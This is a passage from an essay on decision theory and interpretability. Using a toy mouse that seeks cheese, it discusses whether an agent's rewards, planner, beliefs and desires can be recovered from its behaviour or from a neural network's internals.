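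Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair doesn't single out the right one. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program for the policy takes 10,000 bits. Applying a fitting pair's planner to its reward gives the policy, and this step might take another 100 bits of code, so no fitting pair can be shorter than 9,900 bits. But one can build the pairs in the last two rows directly from the policy with a few fixed instructions, so they take perhaps 10,100 bits, which is close to the shortest possible. The description of the mouse that hates cheese is only two minus signs longer than that of the mouse that loves it.

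A pair that matches our own judgement of a person must also specify which of their actions were mistakes, and the policy doesn't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the reasonable pair to be longer than the degenerate ones. This part of the argument is weaker for the mouse, since an efficient cheese-seeker makes no mistakes that need listing. It also depends on the programming language, because a contrived language can give any chosen pair a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, but there is no agreement on what makes a language reasonable. The minus signs are a harder problem, because they add little length in any language that people would want to use.

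Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner that no observation can supply. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. The mouse case needs only a very weak one, that an agent usually does better than chance at getting what it wants. MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness needed the same assumption to distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that avoids it. The assumption is sensible, but it comes from the observer's idea of what wanting is and could not be confirmed by watching which way the mouse turns.

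### Trading beliefs for desires

So far the mouse's beliefs about its surroundings have stayed fixed. McGregor and colleagues showed that one policy can fit very different teleo-environments, which are combinations of a goal and beliefs. In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's decision theory, a change in goal can exactly offset a change in beliefs.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that the theory gives both a probability P and a value U to every proposition, such as "I find cheese". The value of a proposition is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. It helps to write N for the product P × U. If A and B can't both be true, P and N simply add up, and so

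U(A or B) = (N(A) + N(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

Choose the scale so that the proposition "something or other happens" has value 0. Then the following changes leave every preference as it was:

P′ = P + cN,  N′ = aN,  U′ = aU / (1 + cU)

The number a must be positive, and c can be any number for which 1 + cU is positive for every proposition.

Suppose the mouse is about to look behind a hatch, where it will find either cheese or a trap. The table applies the exchange with a = 1 and c = ½.

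| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Cheese, or one half of the trap cases | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.875 | 2/7 |
| Cheese or trap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trap, or one half of the cheese cases | 0.75 | −1/3 | 0.625 | −2/5 |
| Trap | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

In the first description, the mouse has no idea what is behind the hatch and minds a trap as much as it likes cheese. In the second, it is fairly confident of cheese but minds a trap much more than it likes cheese. Both descriptions rank the five propositions in the same order, because U′ rises whenever U does. Changing from the first description to the second multiplies the pair (P, N) by the matrix [[1, ½], [0, 1]]. This is the same kind of change as D, which mixed the robot mouse's cheese and wall signals.

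The condition on c limits how far the exchange can go. If values range from −1 to 1, and some propositions reach each extreme, c can be anything strictly between −1 and 1, so the probability of cheese can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. If a few of the trap cases are disasters worth −10, but the trap is still worth −1 on average, c must be less than 0.1 and the probability of cheese must stay below 0.55. If values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0, because a positive c would violate the condition for some sufficiently bad proposition and a negative c would violate it for some sufficiently good one. The probabilities are then unique, and the values are unique up to a choice of units.

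This helps little with real agents. Broome finds it unclear what is special about preferences that require values unbounded in both directions. A machine with finitely many states distinguishes only finitely many propositions, so its values are bounded and some exchange is always possible.

Other theories fix the split by requiring more preferences. Leonard Savage's theory tests whether an agent thinks two events are equally probable by swapping the prizes attached to them. Suppose the mouse finds cheese on dry days and a trap on wet days. It should be indifferent between this arrangement and the reverse if it thinks dry and wet days are equally likely, but prefer the original if it gives dry days a probability of 0.75. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it doesn't need such comparisons, which can require an agent to imagine causal connections that don't exist. An experimenter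 could actually rewire the hatch, but the mouse's choices would show nothing until it learned about the rewiring, and by then its beliefs would have changed.

The swap test also assumes that cheese is worth the same on dry and wet days. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* shows how to avoid the test without this assumption, by replacing the probabilities with almost any others and compensating by letting the value of each prize depend on the circumstances. For example, the mouse's probability of a dry day could stay at 0.75, with cheese worth 2/3 on dry days and 2 on wet ones, and a trap as bad as cheese is good in the same weather. The original arrangement is then worth 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 2 = 0, and so is the reverse. The mouse is again indifferent, even though it thinks dry days are three times as likely as wet ones.

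### Degrees of belief greater than 1

Savage's result is a representation theorem. If an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, exactly one probability function, paired with a suitable utility function, represents the agent as maximizing expected utility. The theorem does not by itself show that these functions are the agent's beliefs and desires.

Meacham and Weisberg reject this step in *Rejecting Representationalism*. They argue that representing a bank machine as a human teller "with a tireless work ethic" wouldn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. The theorem would still assign Holmes his old beliefs and desires. An interpretationist will reply that this couldn't happen, because having Holmes's beliefs just is having dispositions like his. So the example by itself mostly restates the disagreement.

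Their other arguments are stronger. Belief is connected to much besides choice, including perception, memory and fear. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off their desk. People will also cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not to save $10 on a computer. We can always invent a utility function that makes such behaviour optimal, but then "utility" means only whatever is left of a preference after we subtract belief. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that a theorem about preferences can't establish what beliefs and desires are, and that this takes psychological research. For a neural network, the corresponding work would be interpretability research.

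The philosopher Lyle Zynda had raised a further difficulty in 2000. Take an agent with ordinary probabilities p and replace them with c = 9p + 1. A probability of 0.75 becomes 7.75 and one of 0.25 becomes 3.25. These numbers break the laws of probability, but they produce the same choices if the agent adds up c·u − u instead of p·u, because

(7.75u₁ − u₁) + (3.25u₂ − u₂) = 9 × (0.75u₁ + 0.25u₂)

Zynda suggested treating as real only what all such representations share, and argued that they share only the agent's ranking of propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are. Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves out too much, because we could no longer say that someone thinks rain *much* more likely than snow, or that one person is more confident of rain than another.

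*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes a better test. Two theories of an agent can describe the same psychology if one fixed rule converts each belief number separately, another converts each utility number separately, and the theories still agree about which preferences result. Lengths can be converted in a similar way. If we wrote a length of m metres as 10ᵐ, lengths would multiply instead of adding, and the laws of physics would look different but describe the same world. Zynda's numbers pass the test because 9p + 1 depends only on p. The theory that gives the mouse weather-dependent tastes fails because it assigns cheese two values where the original theory assigned one, and a fixed rule can't convert one number into two.

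The exchange between belief and desire fails as well. Cheese and trap both had a probability of 0.5 but ended up with 0.75 and 0.25, so no rule based only on the old probability could have produced the new ones. By this standard, the confident but fearful mouse has a different mind from the undecided one, even though their preferences agree on every proposition. Potentials give a similar result, since stepping from the start to the middle and stepping back both earned 0 points and now earn 4.5 and −5. Abel and Ho would call the old and new points two forms of one goal, while a realist could say that the two mice have different desires.

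### Could the internals break the ties?

Interpretationists can accept that several descriptions of a network's goal fit its behaviour equally well, and deny that there is any further fact about which is right. Realists hope that how the network computes its choices will give a reason to prefer one description over the others.

To separate a reward from a planner, researchers would need to find one part of the network that specifies what counts as success and another that finds ways to achieve it. They could then swap in a different specification and see whether the rest of the network pursues it. The planner that ignores its reward would fail this test, and so would a lookup table. Trained networks may not have separate parts like these. When researchers gave the Craftax agent new goals by copying in retrained weights, each goal seemed to need a different set.

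Swapping parts doesn't rule out the mouse that hates cheese. Suppose the network stores a number for each passage and takes the passage with the larger number. It would make the same choices if it stored the negatives and took the smaller. Reversing the signs is an invertible change of coordinates, so the same mechanism can be described as loving cheese or as hating it. A ReLU does treat positive and negative numbers differently, but a positive number can represent how bad a passage is as easily as how good it is. The natural convention is to call a quantity a reward if the mechanism acts to increase it. This is reasonable, but the missing assumption then comes from a definition rather than from the network's internals.

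A potential is hard to detect for a related reason. In the corridor, a fully trained learner would store a value of 10 for stepping from the middle to the cheese under the original reward and 5 under the new one. But adding the same amount to the stored value of every action in a state doesn't change which action the learner chooses, so 5 could be the same estimate as 10, measured from a different zero. The incoming reward fixes the zero during training, but once the weights are frozen, the network's choices don't depend on where the zero is.

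Internals are more likely to help with the exchange between belief and desire. Friedman and Duede's point about belief and acceptance suggests a test: beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change. Suppose a network holds P and N for each possibility, and an experimenter makes the trap more painful, lowering its value from −1 to −1.5, without changing the evidence. A probe for P still gives 0.5 for the trap, but a probe for P + N/2 drops from 0.25 to 0.125 (or to 0.14 if we rescale so that cheese and trap add up to 1). This difference is a reason to prefer the description in which the mouse is undecided, and it holds in any linear coordinates if the probes are transformed to match.

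Someone who favours describing the mouse as fearful could defend that description by letting the share of N in the mixture vary with the stakes. If the share fell from 0.5 to about 0.36 as the trap got worse, the rescaled probability of the trap would stay at 0.25. A nonlinear relabelling can do this, although no single linear probe can. A realist therefore has to restrict the relabellings, and might allow only those that convert beliefs and values separately. But this rule assumes that we already know which internal quantities are the beliefs. If we start from P′ and N′, the original probability looks like a mixture, because P = P′ − N′/2. If an activation function acted separately on P, a realist might trust that axis more, but this would show only that the network handles P separately, not that P is a belief.

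A network might also never compute desire and confidence separately. In the first robot mouse, the cheese signal's weight of 2 could reflect a strong desire for cheese or great confidence in the signal that locates it. It could be a value of 2 multiplied by a confidence of 1, or a value of 4 multiplied by a confidence of 0.5. The network stores only the product, so no change of coordinates will recover the factors. For this mouse, there may be no fact about how much of the weight comes from desire.
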